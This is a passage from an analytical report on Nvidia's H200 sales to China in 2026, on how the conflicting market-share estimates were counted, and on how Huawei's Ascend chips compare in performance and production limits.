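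The same arithmetic supports a firmer conclusion about the stock in Hong Kong. Nvidia cannot plausibly have recorded most of it as sales to China during the two quarters. Its Chinese H200 sales in that period came to less than $3.3 billion. If they had included all 600,000 chips, the average price would have been under $5,500, less than half of what Nvidia charged for the much weaker H20 in 2024. Most of the stock was probably still unsold, which would fit the Financial Times' report that Nvidia itself was holding chips built for Chinese customers.

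### Prices on the mainland

The October server price is also evidence about demand. Six million yuan is about $900,000, or more than $110,000 for each H200 in the server. Buyers faced this price for a chip two generations behind Nvidia's newest, while some 600,000 H200s were across the border in Hong Kong.

The figure is an asking price in an unofficial market, and it comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried. A few desperate buyers can set a high price when very little is for sale, so the figure is a better guide to what someone would pay for eight chips than to what ByteDance would pay for 100,000.

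Rising costs may also explain part of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain a tripling. Memory had become much more expensive everywhere during 2026, and an AI server contains a lot of it, but Nvidia expected higher component costs to take only three or four percentage points off its gross margin. Restricted supply is a better explanation. The same source said that servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan each.

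Large companies' orders also suggest that they are not satisfied with Chinese chips. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, nearly fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. These figures count orders rather than deliveries, and the companies may have asked for more than they expected to get, as they seem to have done with the H20. Even so, companies satisfied with Chinese chips would have little reason to order weaker Nvidia hardware on this scale.

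This is a serious problem for the claim that the H200 came too late because Chinese chips already dominated the market. The buyers had American licences, the chips existed, and a seller on the mainland was asking three times the previous year's price. The most obvious reason the buyers didn't get the chips is that Beijing refused large-scale imports.

But the offer seems to have given Washington less influence over Chinese policy than some had hoped. Strong demand from Chinese companies did not persuade the NDRC to allow imports of the H200. Beijing was prepared to let its largest technology companies go short of chips, or pay far more for them, to protect the market for domestic chips.

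### The halt of 17 November

Nvidia ended the trade before either government formally did. On 17 November 2026, Kress told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. It was her first earnings call as interim chief executive, five days after Nvidia announced Huang's resignation (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

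Kress's statement covers licensed Hopper products, including the H200. Headlines such as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) make it sound broader. She did not say that Nvidia would stop selling the RTX Pro 5500, for instance.

Nvidia's explicit statement that shipments had stopped was new. The company also left licensed Hopper sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter, but it had come to do this when it could not predict sales there, so the omission alone was weak evidence of a halt. In August, it had assumed no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres, and it then sold $2.4 billion of them.

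Several events coincided with the halt, which makes its cause hard to identify. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links the halt to Huang's departure and to new US rules on remote access to chips, issued the day before. It also reports that Nvidia had just set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle. His remark is consistent with pressure from Washington, Beijing or both. Beijing's import restrictions alone might have made further shipments pointless, but they had been in place all year, so they do not explain the timing.

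Nvidia could afford the halt. Its data-centre revenue had grown by $18.6 billion in one quarter, nearly eight times its licensed Hopper sales to China. Kerravala reports that the company raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from about 70% to about 75% on the same call that it announced the halt.

The American licences remained in place, so Nvidia could in principle resume shipments without a new decision from Trump. Kress spoke of shipments to China, which under US export rules includes Hong Kong, but she did not say what would happen to the chips already there. If Nvidia still owns most of them, as its revenue suggests, Beijing's approval of the imports is no longer enough to release them to Chinese companies, because Nvidia would also have to agree to sell them.

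## What the market-share figures count

Nvidia's November halt ended a trade that had been a small part of the Chinese market all year. Its share depends on who was counting and what they counted. People who argue that Nvidia has lost China repeatedly cite four figures. The research firm IDC found that Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% in 2025. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, forecast in August 2026 that Chinese chips would take nearly 90% of the high-end market that year. The brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia to keep about 8%. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% to zero by May 2026.

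These figures describe differently defined markets, and only IDC counted chips that companies had already shipped, so together they don't measure a single decline.

| Source | Period | Share | Market | Unit given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | Nvidia 55%, AMD 4%, Chinese 41% | AI accelerator cards | Chips shipped |
| IDC | January to June 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% | Data-centre AI accelerators | Chips shipped |
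| TrendForce, June | 2026, forecast | Foreign 21%, Chinese 79% | AI servers | None |
| TrendForce, August | 2026, forecast | Chinese nearly 90% | High-end AI chips | None, probably chips |
| Bernstein | 2026, forecast | Nvidia 8%, Huawei 50% | AI chips | None |
| Huang | Before the controls; May 2026 | Nvidia 95%; zero | Undefined | None |

### The counts and the forecasts

IDC's 2025 figures, in a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), cover about 4 million cards. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of them, AMD 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* takes its headline figure from this count. A table in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* credits its numbers to TrendForce, but they match IDC's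 company by company, so the table is not an independent count.

IDC's later figures, reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), cover the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia was still the largest single supplier, but Chinese companies together had overtaken it.

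Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's count of 991,000 GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, and 1.016 million accelerators of other designs, including Huawei's. Nvidia made 678,000 of the GPUs, and AMD and Chinese companies made the other 313,000. The domestic share was therefore between about 51%, if AMD made all of those 313,000, and 66%, if it made none. This treats all the non-GPU accelerators as Chinese, which is nearly right, since four Chinese companies made 95% of them. The headline figure of above 60% in 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026) falls within that range.

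The claim that Chinese chips now make up most sales is therefore correct for 2026 if sales are measured by the number of chips. James's phrase "corner the China market" is too strong, because an American company is still the biggest seller there.

TrendForce's forecasts give Chinese companies a much larger share. In June, it expected foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). The figure of nearly 90% comes from TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published seven weeks later, and covers only high-end chips. This narrower scope probably explains more of the gap between the forecasts than any change over the summer. TrendForce also expected shipments of Chinese high-end chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, which suggests it was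 counting units.

TrendForce and IDC disagree even about 2025, a year that was already over. TrendForce puts foreign suppliers' share at 34%, while IDC puts it at 59%. That 25-point difference is larger than the fall in Nvidia's share between IDC's two counts. If the starting point comes from one firm and the end point from the other, the decline can look much steeper or shallower depending on which firm is used for which.

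Bernstein's 8% figure for Nvidia's share of China's AI-chip market is a forecast made before the H200 was on offer there. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported it on 5 December 2025, three days before Trump cleared the H200, but later articles quote it as if it described how the H200 had fared. Reports also differ on Bernstein's estimate for 2025. TMTPost gives 54%, while the Associated Press report on ChinaTechNews gives about 40%. The lower number is more recent, so Bernstein may have revised its estimate.

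Huang's 95% is roughly credible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Nvidia at 90% of China's AI computing power before the export controls. His "zero" is better read as referring to official sales of new accelerators, and Tom's Hardware also assumed there were none in the first half of 2026. Huang also had a reason to stress the loss. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), he has often complained that US policy forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a $50 billion market.

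### Which Nvidia chips did IDC count?

Huang's zero and IDC's 678,000 chips refer to overlapping months, and the 2025 count is similarly hard to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales. A 44% fall to 678,000 implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in the first half of 2025, which leaves about a million of that year's total for the second half. But Nvidia's licensed H20 sales after the American reversal amounted to only about 5,000 chips.

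So almost none of the Nvidia chips that IDC counted in the second half of 2025 were newly licensed H20s. They could be weaker cards that need no licence, older stock that server makers installed late, smuggled chips, or a mixture. 凤凰网 points out that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300, two unlicensed Blackwell chips.

IDC's market-share figures count units, so a B300 and a modest graphics card each count as one chip. Chinese companies ordered more RTX Pro 5500 cards than the total number of accelerators IDC counted in the first half of the year. If Nvidia delivered those cards and IDC included them, Nvidia's share of units could rise back above half without any H200 sales.

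Nvidia shipped nearly three times as many chips as Huawei in 2025 on IDC's count, but Huawei earned more from its AI chips than Nvidia did from the H20. Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, and the company expected about $12 billion in 2026, according to the Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Nvidia's H20 revenue was about $4.7 billion between late January 2025 and January 2026.

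According to Nvidia's accounts, its licensed Hopper sales to China were under $3.3 billion in the two quarters to October 2026. If Huawei's $12 billion is half the 2026 market, as Bernstein predicted, those sales are at most 14% of it. This check is crude because it mixes sources and leaves out Nvidia's weaker cards, but the result is closer to Bernstein's 8% than to IDC's 34%. Bernstein's and IDC's figures may be compatible if many of the chips IDC counted were cheap.

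### From chips to computing power

For AI developers, the number of chips matters less than what the chips can do together. Suppose Chinese chips make up a share *s* of the units sold, and each has *r* times the computing power of a foreign chip. If a foreign chip counts as 1, the Chinese chips contribute *s* × *r* and the foreign ones contribute 1 − *s*. The Chinese share of computing power is then:

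sr / (sr + 1 − s)

If *r* is one third, for illustration, a 40% share of units supplies 18% of the computing power, and a 90% share supplies 75%.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. This gives a better value for *r*, 0.59 of an H100 per chip. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so *r* is also 0.59 against the H200.

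The value of *r* is very different for other foreign chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips worldwide in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. The average Nvidia chip is therefore equal to 3.9 H100s, which lowers *r* to 0.15. But the H20 has less than 15% of the H100's performance, so the average Ascend is about 3.9 times as powerful as an H20.

| Foreign chip in the comparison | r | 40% of units | 60% of units | 90% of units |
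|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.33 | 18% | 33% | 75% |
| H200 | 0.59 | 28% | 47% | 84% |
| Average Nvidia chip of 2026 | 0.15 | 9% | 18% | 57% |
| H20 | 3.9 | 72% | 85% | 97% |

People usually convert unit counts to computing power to show that the counts overstate the Chinese share. The counts do overstate it when the comparison is with the H200, since Chinese chips would need to make up 63% of the units to supply half the computing power. When the comparison is with the H20, the counts understate it. Chinese chips made up around 60% of units in the first half of 2026 and supplied between a fifth and six-sevenths of the new computing power, depending on which Nvidia chips IDC included in its total. That range is too wide to be of much use, and only a breakdown by product would narrow it.

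The table also treats every Chinese chip as an average Ascend, which is generous. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* describes Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E as largely comparable to the H20. If all non-Huawei Chinese chips performed at that level, the average *r* against the H200 in the first half of 2026 would be between 0.34 and 0.40, close to the illustrative third. That assumption probably underrates the newer designs, so the true value is likely between 0.34 and 0.59.

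These values of *r* don't account for memory or software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's CANN software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

### This year's sales and the chips already installed

Accelerators last for years, so China still runs many it bought when Nvidia had almost the whole market. It also runs smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents.

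Huawei's entire output for 2026 would add 880,000 to that. If every chip went to a Chinese buyer and nobody retired any old ones, Huawei's new chips would make up only about 31% of the new total. Chinese developers could therefore still do much of their work on Nvidia hardware even if domestic chips made up 90% of one year's high-end sales. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, makes the same distinction for the most demanding work.

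### Who makes the Chinese chips

Huawei accounts for about half of the domestic chips. The rest come from at least ten other designers, of which IDC's published figures identify the largest:

| Designer | Owner | Chips in 2025 | Share of the whole market, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Independent | 812,000 | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head | Alibaba | 265,000 | 7% (about 140,000) |
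| Cambricon | Independent | 116,000 | 5% (about 100,000) |
| Kunlunxin | Baidu | 116,000 | 4% (about 80,000) |
| Hygon | Independent | 83,000 | 3% (about 60,000) |
| MetaX | Independent | 66,000 | Not published |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Independent | 49,000 | Not published |

Cambricon shipped nearly as many chips in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected to sell more than 500,000 of its flagship accelerators. If that was a target for 2026, Cambricon was still far short of it in June.

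Moore Threads, which started in graphics cards, is too small to have its own line in IDC's figures. When it announced Huashan, its first GPU designed only for AI, its chief executive Zhang Jianzhong said there would be "no more need to wait for advanced products from overseas", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease*. All the designers outside the table together shipped about 133,000 chips in 2025, so most buyers then had little choice but to wait or buy from Huawei.

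Alibaba and Baidu designed their chips first for their own use. They tested them on their own models and cloud services before offering them to outsiders, according to Huxiu's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in March that annual revenue at T-Head, its chip unit, had reached on the order of 10 billion yuan, or about $1.5 billion. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, has gone further in finding outside customers, winning between 70% and 100% of several lots in a tender by China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator. Baidu wants to list Kunlunxin separately at a valuation of around $50 billion.

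Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and the smaller GPU companies have to win orders from outside customers. Those customers may also see them as safer suppliers. ByteDance, for example, might hesitate to depend on a chip from Alibaba, its competitor in cloud computing and AI models.

TrendForce forecast in June that Chinese chip suppliers would have 56% of the 2026 AI server market, with another 23% going to chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves, for a combined domestic share of 79%. Excluding the internet companies' own chips from the market lowers the domestic share to 73%.

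Protection explains only part of that 23%. American companies such as Google also design their own accelerators, even though they can freely buy Nvidia's best chips. Huxiu reports that a chip tuned to its owner's models can be 1.5 to 3 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose GPU and cut the cost of computing by more than 35%. These figures come from the industry and probably describe good cases. Still, Alibaba would have some reason to use its own chips for inference even if Beijing let in every H200.

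The designers also compete for factory capacity. Huxiu puts supply from the relevant production process at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at about 2.6 million chips, roughly 40% short of demand, and reports that Huawei has long-term contracts for about 43% of the capacity. It also describes demand as more than ten times supply, which cannot refer to the same thing as the 40% shortfall. Either way, a small designer's sales depend partly on how many chips it can get made.

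### Purchasing rules and subsidies

The Chinese government pushes buyers toward domestic chips in several ways, most strongly when it funds the data centre. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

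This affects a large part of the market, because local governments have been building AI data centres across the provinces. Khaleej Times reported that many of those projects already carried implicit instructions to "buy Chinese" in 2025. By August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware headlines, China had also added domestic AI chips to its "secure and reliable" procurement list for the first time and drafted a $295 billion plan for a national data-centre network with 80% domestic chips. The procurement list guides purchases by government bodies and state companies.

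We can learn very little from these buyers' choices about whether a Chinese chip is better value than an H200. Even Kunlunxin's success with China Mobile is weaker evidence than it seems, because China Mobile is state-owned and had strong reasons to choose a Chinese supplier whatever the alternatives cost.

The pressure on private companies is less formal. In September 2025, regulators barred the largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, including the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). The size of the RTX Pro 5500 orders a year later suggests that either the ban did not cover that card or the companies expected officials to relent.

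Buyers also have financial incentives to choose domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on them. Chinese chips generally use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and the discount was meant to make up for this. It would therefore make Chinese chips more competitive on running costs than their engineering alone would.

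Beijing has backed down where Chinese chips were not good enough. Tom's Hardware reports that the government rolled back demands for companies to train models on domestic hardware. This and the exception for training that it considered in July 2026 suggest that officials do not take a high domestic share as proof that Chinese chips can do every job.

### What the shares reveal about buyers' preferences

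The domestic share of high-end sales depends heavily on how many H200s Beijing allows in. TrendForce makes the same point in its August forecast, calling H200 shipments into China "highly uncertain" and crediting government policy with helping domestic suppliers expand.

A rough example shows how sensitive the figure is. Suppose the Chinese high-end chips of 2026 were just Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends, and they made up 90% of the market. The foreign remainder would be about 167,000 chips. Now suppose Beijing had released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, and companies had bought them on top of the Ascends. The domestic share would drop from 90% to 66% of the chips and, with *r* at 0.59, to 53% of the computing power, even though Chinese chips had not become worse and nobody had changed their mind about them.

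The assumption that companies would have bought both American and Chinese chips seems reasonable while chips are scarce. Rui Ma, founder of the consultancy Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June that demand in China still exceeded supply. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expected the big cloud companies to use a mix of the two for inference. "Chinese hyperscalers simply cannot afford to wait," he said in the firm's *Chinese companies are ramping up homegrown AI chips* (2026). The high asking prices for H200 servers on the mainland also suggest that chips are scarce.

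Nvidia would probably not regain its 95% share even if both governments lifted their restrictions on its chips. Huawei's customers have spent money adapting their software, Alibaba and Baidu have their own chips, and state-funded buyers would presumably still follow their instructions. Huawei is also not the only source of growth, since nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies would probably keep a substantial share of an open market, especially in inference, but the published figures don't show whether it would be more than half.

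## Huawei's Ascend chips against the H200: performance and output

Huawei makes about half of all Chinese AI chips, so how well Chinese companies could manage without the H200 depends largely on what Huawei's Ascend accelerators can do and how many it can produce. In late August 2026, just after the first H200s reached the mainland, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that buyers had taken every available 910C and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200.

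### The chips compared

Huawei had two current accelerators on the market in autumn 2026: the 910C, which went into mass production in early 2025, and the 950PR, which went on sale in March 2026. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said that only small numbers of the 950PR had reached the market and that systems built from a third chip, the 950DT, were still in testing. He expected volume deliveries of those systems to begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, Huxiu reported in October.

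| | Nvidia H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Shipping | Shipping | Shipping in small numbers | In testing |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989.5 | 752 | 486 | 547 |
| 8-bit floating-point speed (same unit) | 1,979 | No such mode | 919 | 1,034 |
| Memory | 141 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
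| Link speed, both directions together | 900 GB/s | 784 GB/s | 2,016 GB/s | 2,016 GB/s |
| Power | 700 W | 700 W | 600 W for a slower version | No figure |

The 950 chip figures are for the fastest versions in Huawei's white paper, as compiled in *Ascend 910*, a reference page on the Ascend family. Epoch AI gives the 910C's arithmetic speed and power, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives its link speed.

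The 910C comes closest to the H200 at 16 bits, with 76% of its speed. The 910C's successor, the 950DT, is Huawei's newest chip but reaches only 55%. The 950DT's TPP, the measure used in the US export rules, is also lower, at about 8,750, while Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* (2025) gives 12,032 for the 910C. The 950DT is better for models that use 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format the 910C lacks, but it has only about half the H200's speed in that format.

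The 950DT comes closer to the H200 in memory speed. The H200 reads a 70-gigabyte model from memory in about 15 milliseconds, compared with 17.5 for the 950DT, 22 for the 910C and 44 for the 950PR.

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt before it writes anything. The model can handle all the prompt's tokens together, so the chip reads the parameters once for thousands of tokens, and slow memory matters much less. Decoding, the stage in which the model produces its answer token by token, needs the fast memory of the 950DT.

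This difference makes some of Huawei's marketing misleading. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, Huawei claims 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20 for the Atlas 350, which carries a slower version of the 950PR. The card's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.9 times the H20's. But its memory delivers 1.4 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the H20, so the H20 should decode faster for a single user. The card's links are also much slower than the bare chip's, at most 424 gigabytes per second.

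Makers' peak figures are a poor guide to the speed users get. DeepSeek tested the 910C and found that it ran models at about 60% of the speed of an H100. Epoch AI converts this to 593 trillion operations per second, or about 80% of the 910C's peak, but its conversion assumes the H100 was running at its own peak, which it rarely does. In tests by SemiAnalysis, H100s reached 700–750 trillion operations per second. Sixty percent of that is 420–450 trillion, less than 60% of the 910C's peak. DeepSeek's result therefore suggests that the 910C loses more of its peak speed in use than Nvidia's chips do.

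Price does not clearly make up for this. Epoch AI assumed a 950DT would cost about $20,000, a price at which it would match Nvidia's Blackwell B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. By September, according to a Reuters report relayed by Huxiu, sellers were quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,500. At that price the 950DT offers about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar. An H200 cost roughly the same on the mainland's unofficial market in October 2025, before prices there tripled.

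Huawei has announced chips stronger than the 950DT but has not yet released any. In September 2025 it published a roadmap that ran through the 960 and 970, and a year later it moved up the 960's release. Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, reports that the 960 will arrive nine months early, with the first version due in early 2027. According to the roadmap, the 960 will perform about 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, the same as the H200. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, it will match the H200's speed about three years after Nvidia started shipping that chip.

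### Many weak chips in one system

Huawei connects more chips to compensate for the weakness of each one. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide its parameters among many. Each chip works on its own part and sends the results to the others, often many times for a single token. If the links between chips are slow, the chips spend much of their time idle.

A scale-up domain is a group of chips that share the fastest links. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack with copper cables, and each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Outside the rack, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes per second. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with copper links within each rack and optical links between racks. Each chip can send about 400 gigabytes per second, and according to Epoch AI the network can carry traffic from all 384 chips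 at that full rate.

According to Epoch AI, a Blackwell B200 can perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and uses 1,000 watts.

1. Huawei's speed: 384 × 752 trillion = 289 quadrillion operations per second.
2. Nvidia's speed: 72 × 2,250 trillion = 162 quadrillion.
3. Huawei's power: 384 × 700 watts = 269 kilowatts.
4. Nvidia's power: 72 × 1,000 watts = 72 kilowatts.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | H200s with the same total speed as CloudMatrix |
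|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 292 |
| 16-bit speed (quadrillion operations per second) | 289 | 162 | 289 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1,402 TB/s |
| Power of the chips | 269 kW | 72 kW | 204 kW |
| Kilowatts per quadrillion operations per second | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Huawei's system is 1.8 times as fast as Nvidia's, but it uses 5.3 times as many chips and 3.7 times as much electricity, or about twice as much electricity for the same amount of arithmetic. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, because these totals leave out switches, optical links and cooling, and Huawei's system needs more switches and optical links.

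Electricity is a small expense compared with the purchase price of a CloudMatrix 384, which is about $8.2 million. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running its chips for a year costs about $190,000. Even if the rest of the system doubled that, the yearly bill would be less than 5% of the purchase price. Huawei's more serious problem is that it cannot make nearly enough chips.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger and is supposed to join up to 8,192 of the 950DTs in 160 cabinets. In a comparison relayed by TrendForce, Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's coming Rubin rack and 6.7 times the computing power. This comparison makes Huawei's chips look stronger than they are because it counts each of the Rubin rack's 72 packages as two chips, one for each large piece of silicon inside, but counts each 950DT as one although it also contains two. Counting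 packages on both sides, Huawei needs 114 times as many to get 6.7 times the power, so one Rubin package would have about 17 times the computing power of one 950DT.

Huawei also cannot give 8,192 chips the uniform connections of a single rack. Epoch AI describes a hierarchy with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested. Huawei's link speed for the 950DT is the rate at which a chip can send data into this network, and the data may arrive at a distant chip more slowly. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well the network handles this traffic.

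Mixture-of-experts models suit this design better than some others do. Their parameters are divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with less to store and read, and the messages between chips are small. Huawei's large systems could run such models well if the software keeps most of the traffic local. Training a very large model is harder because the chips must constantly exchange large volumes of adjustments to the parameters.

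Huawei has at least shown that it can build and sell the smaller system in quantity. It had deployed more than 300 by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to *Ascend 910*. A thousand full systems would contain 384,000 Ascend 910C chips.

### How an Ascend gets made

SMIC, the contract chipmaker (foundry) that makes the Ascend 950, has to print the chip's circuits on silicon wafers without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. EUV machines draw very fine lines using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and gets comparable lines by printing one layer in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment.

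SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin. Production capacity is also short. According to Huxiu, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in September that China's advanced chip production could not keep up with demand, and that Huawei's phones need the same production lines as its Ascend chips.

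Many of the chips on a finished wafer do not work. The share that does, called the yield, falls steeply as each piece of silicon, or die, gets larger. A simple model is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, a die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of 12%.

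The formula also helps explain why the 950DT is slower at 16 bits than the 910C. Both chips contain two compute dies, but Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. More of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and with Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, the yield rises from 18% to 35%. Ignoring losses at the edge, one wafer gives about nine 910C chips or 31 of the 950DT. Together, the 31 chips do about 2.4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the nine 910Cs, although each is slower.

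Real yields are probably better than this, partly because Huawei can switch off faulty sections and sell the die as a weaker model. The 950 has 36 compute cores, and Huawei lists versions with 32 and 28. In 2025 Epoch AI put SMIC's reported yields below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same class of process.

The 910C depended less on SMIC than Huawei's public image might suggest. A teardown found compute dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the dies through intermediaries, including the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, despite US controls. By one estimate, it obtained more than two million dies, enough for a million 910Cs before losses. TSMC has since stopped supplying Sophgo.

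### Memory, the tightest limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits output more than wafers do. Huawei's reported 43% share of SMIC's relevant capacity would be enough for about 1.1 million chips, several times as many as Chinese-made HBM could equip in 2026.

Chinese companies saw the shortage coming. In the last months of 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, they bought about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could still make from them in 2026:

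1. The 13 million stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in total. If Huawei got 80%, it had about 166 million.
2. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost in packages that failed.
3. The remaining 45 million or so are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, allowing for the same losses.

Memory smuggled in 2025 raises the total to about 430,000 chips. Epoch AI calls that part of the estimate speculative because it infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

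For the 950PR, Huawei avoided the problem. It describes the chip's memory as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. The bandwidth is half the 910C's, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* concludes that in-house memory frees Huawei from production constraints. That is not true of the 950DT. It may be roughly true of the 950PR, although that chip's price rose by a third during 2026.

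The 950DT needs real HBM, and the main Chinese candidate to supply it is CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. The H200 uses HBM3E, but one source said CXMT's version performed more like the older HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months, which suggests that its customers badly need the memory.

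On 25 November, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its own. Two days later, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would disclose a design with twice the data-connection density of its Korean rivals' current products, though designing such memory is very different from producing it at a good yield.

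The last step is packaging, which joins the compute dies and memory with thousands of tiny wires. Huawei cannot use TSMC's packaging service, but China has large, experienced packaging companies. Epoch AI assumes in its model that 80% of packages work. Each failure wastes scarce memory as well as compute dies, but packaging seems to hold Huawei back less than HBM does.

### How many Ascends?

Published figures for Huawei's output vary widely, partly because they count different things.

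| Period | Ascend chips | Source | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | Press reports that Epoch AI cited in July 2025 | Huawei's production target |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Estimated production |
| 2025 | 812,000 | IDC, 2026 | Shipments in China |
| January to June 2026 | 572,000 | IDC, 2026 | Shipments in China |
| 2026 | 750,000 | Press reports, 2026 | Huawei's plan for the 950PR alone |
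| 2026 | 1.5 million | Wall Street Journal, 2026 | Shipments that Huawei expects |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI, 2026 | Modelled production from all sources of memory |
| 2026 | 240,000 | Epoch AI, 2026 | The part of that production with Chinese-made HBM |

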